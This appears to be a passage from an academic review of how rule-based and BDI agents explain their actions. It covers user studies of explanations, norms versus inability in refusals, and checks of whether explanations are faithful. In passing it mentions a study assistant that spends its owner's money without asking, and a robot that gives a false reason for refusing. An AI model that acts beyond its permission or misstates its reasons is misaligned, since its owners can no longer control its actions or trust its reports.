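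Winikoff and colleagues recruited 109 people online and asked them to rank five explanations of the coffee choice, which was different for each of three groups. The two highest-ranked explanations were one that combined a valuing with beliefs and one that compared the chosen coffee with the alternatives. A vague valuing, that this was the best coffee available, ranked last except in the group where Jo went to the shop. The comparison may therefore have mattered more than the mention of a preference.

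Their second study used a phone assistant called SAM, which buys its owner a bus ticket although she usually walks or cycles home. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, report how each element changed the odds that participants would prefer an explanation:

| Element | Example | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| valuing | The bus is the quickest option, and speed matters most to you. | about 11 times as high |
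| belief | No bicycle was available. | about 2.3 times as high |
| desire | I wanted to let you catch the bus. | about 1.7 times as high |
| link | I had to buy a ticket so that you could take the bus. | about 0.3 times as high |

The best explanation combined valuings and beliefs. It was longer than two of the others, so Winikoff and Sidorenko advise against limiting explanations to a single belief or desire. They are more cautious about links, because only one of the five explanations contained any, and it was also the longest. People's trust in SAM was moderately correlated with their general trust in technology (0.46, among 74 participants), so explanations could also affect it.

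Both studies measured which explanations people liked, not whether the explanations helped them predict the agent or change its behaviour. Neither study tested norms. SAM spent its owner's money without asking, so she might reasonably want to know who had allowed this, but none of the five explanations included this. Malle's types of reason don't treat permission as a separate type either. A person who says "I wasn't allowed to" is presumably reporting a belief about a rule. The psychological evidence therefore supports separating ability from reasons more directly than it supports separating wants from duties.

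The studies also did not cover refusals. If someone asks Winikoff and colleagues' system why the agent took an action that it did not take, the system returns a symbol meaning that the question makes no sense. Its explanations also cannot refer to norms, so Jo would have to explain a ban on a coffee machine as an inability or a dislike. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, treats norms as something that BDI agents can follow or violate, which would allow an explanation to refer to a norm.

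### When the stated reason is not the real one

An explanation is faithful if the rules it names produced the action. Logic programs have an advantage here because a tool can read the rules the solver used. The simplest check is to remove the named rule and run the program again. If the robot says it left the pills because of the prohibition, it should fetch them once the prohibition is gone. When several reasons are each sufficient, the behaviour changes only after the designer removes all of them.

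The check covers the rules but not the sentences the user reads. Xclingo prints whatever text the designer attached to a rule, and the scheduler of Merhout and Inclezan does the same with its policies. If somebody attaches "I cannot reach the pills" to the prohibition, the robot will give a false explanation even though the tool traced the right rule. Eiter and colleagues mention early work that uses a language model to translate conflicting rules into ordinary prose, which could introduce similar errors.

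Most of the tools in their survey also reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. A tree shows that certain rules support a conclusion, not which steps the solver took to find it. This hardly matters to someone who wants to change the robot's behaviour, but it matters if the program used for the explanation can differ from the one the agent acted on. For example, an explanation computed from today's rules may be wrong about an action from last week, when the agent had different beliefs. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* avoids this by answering questions such as "why X rather than Y?" from a record of what a BDI agent did, together with the triggers and conditions of its plans.

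When an agent combines rules with a learned policy, as in the Pac-Man games, the rules can faithfully explain why it avoided a forbidden move, but a rule-based explanation of why it chose one permitted move over another would be a guess.

The designer's choice of category is harder to check. Consider three ways to keep the household robot from fetching the pills:

| What the program contains | Refusal | If the owner then asks for the pills |
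|---|---|---|
| no `desirable(fetch_pills)` | "I had no reason to" | the robot fetches them |
| `-permitted(fetch_pills)` | "I was not allowed to" | the robot still refuses |
| `blocked(fetch_pills)` | "I could not" | the robot still refuses |

Here a request counts as a reason, so it adds `desirable(fetch_pills)` to the program. This distinguishes the absence of a wish from a prohibition. The scheduler would pass a similar test if Yanni could withdraw her preference herself and doing so removed the policy. If she had to ask the hospital to change the program, her wish, which is already called a rule, would also function as one.

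Asking the robot to fetch the pills does not show whether the prohibition or the block is stopping it. Either one keeps the robot from acting until somebody deletes its line, and deleting either line would pass the check for faithfulness. To find out whether the robot really could not fetch the pills, the owner has to check the shelf for an obstacle.
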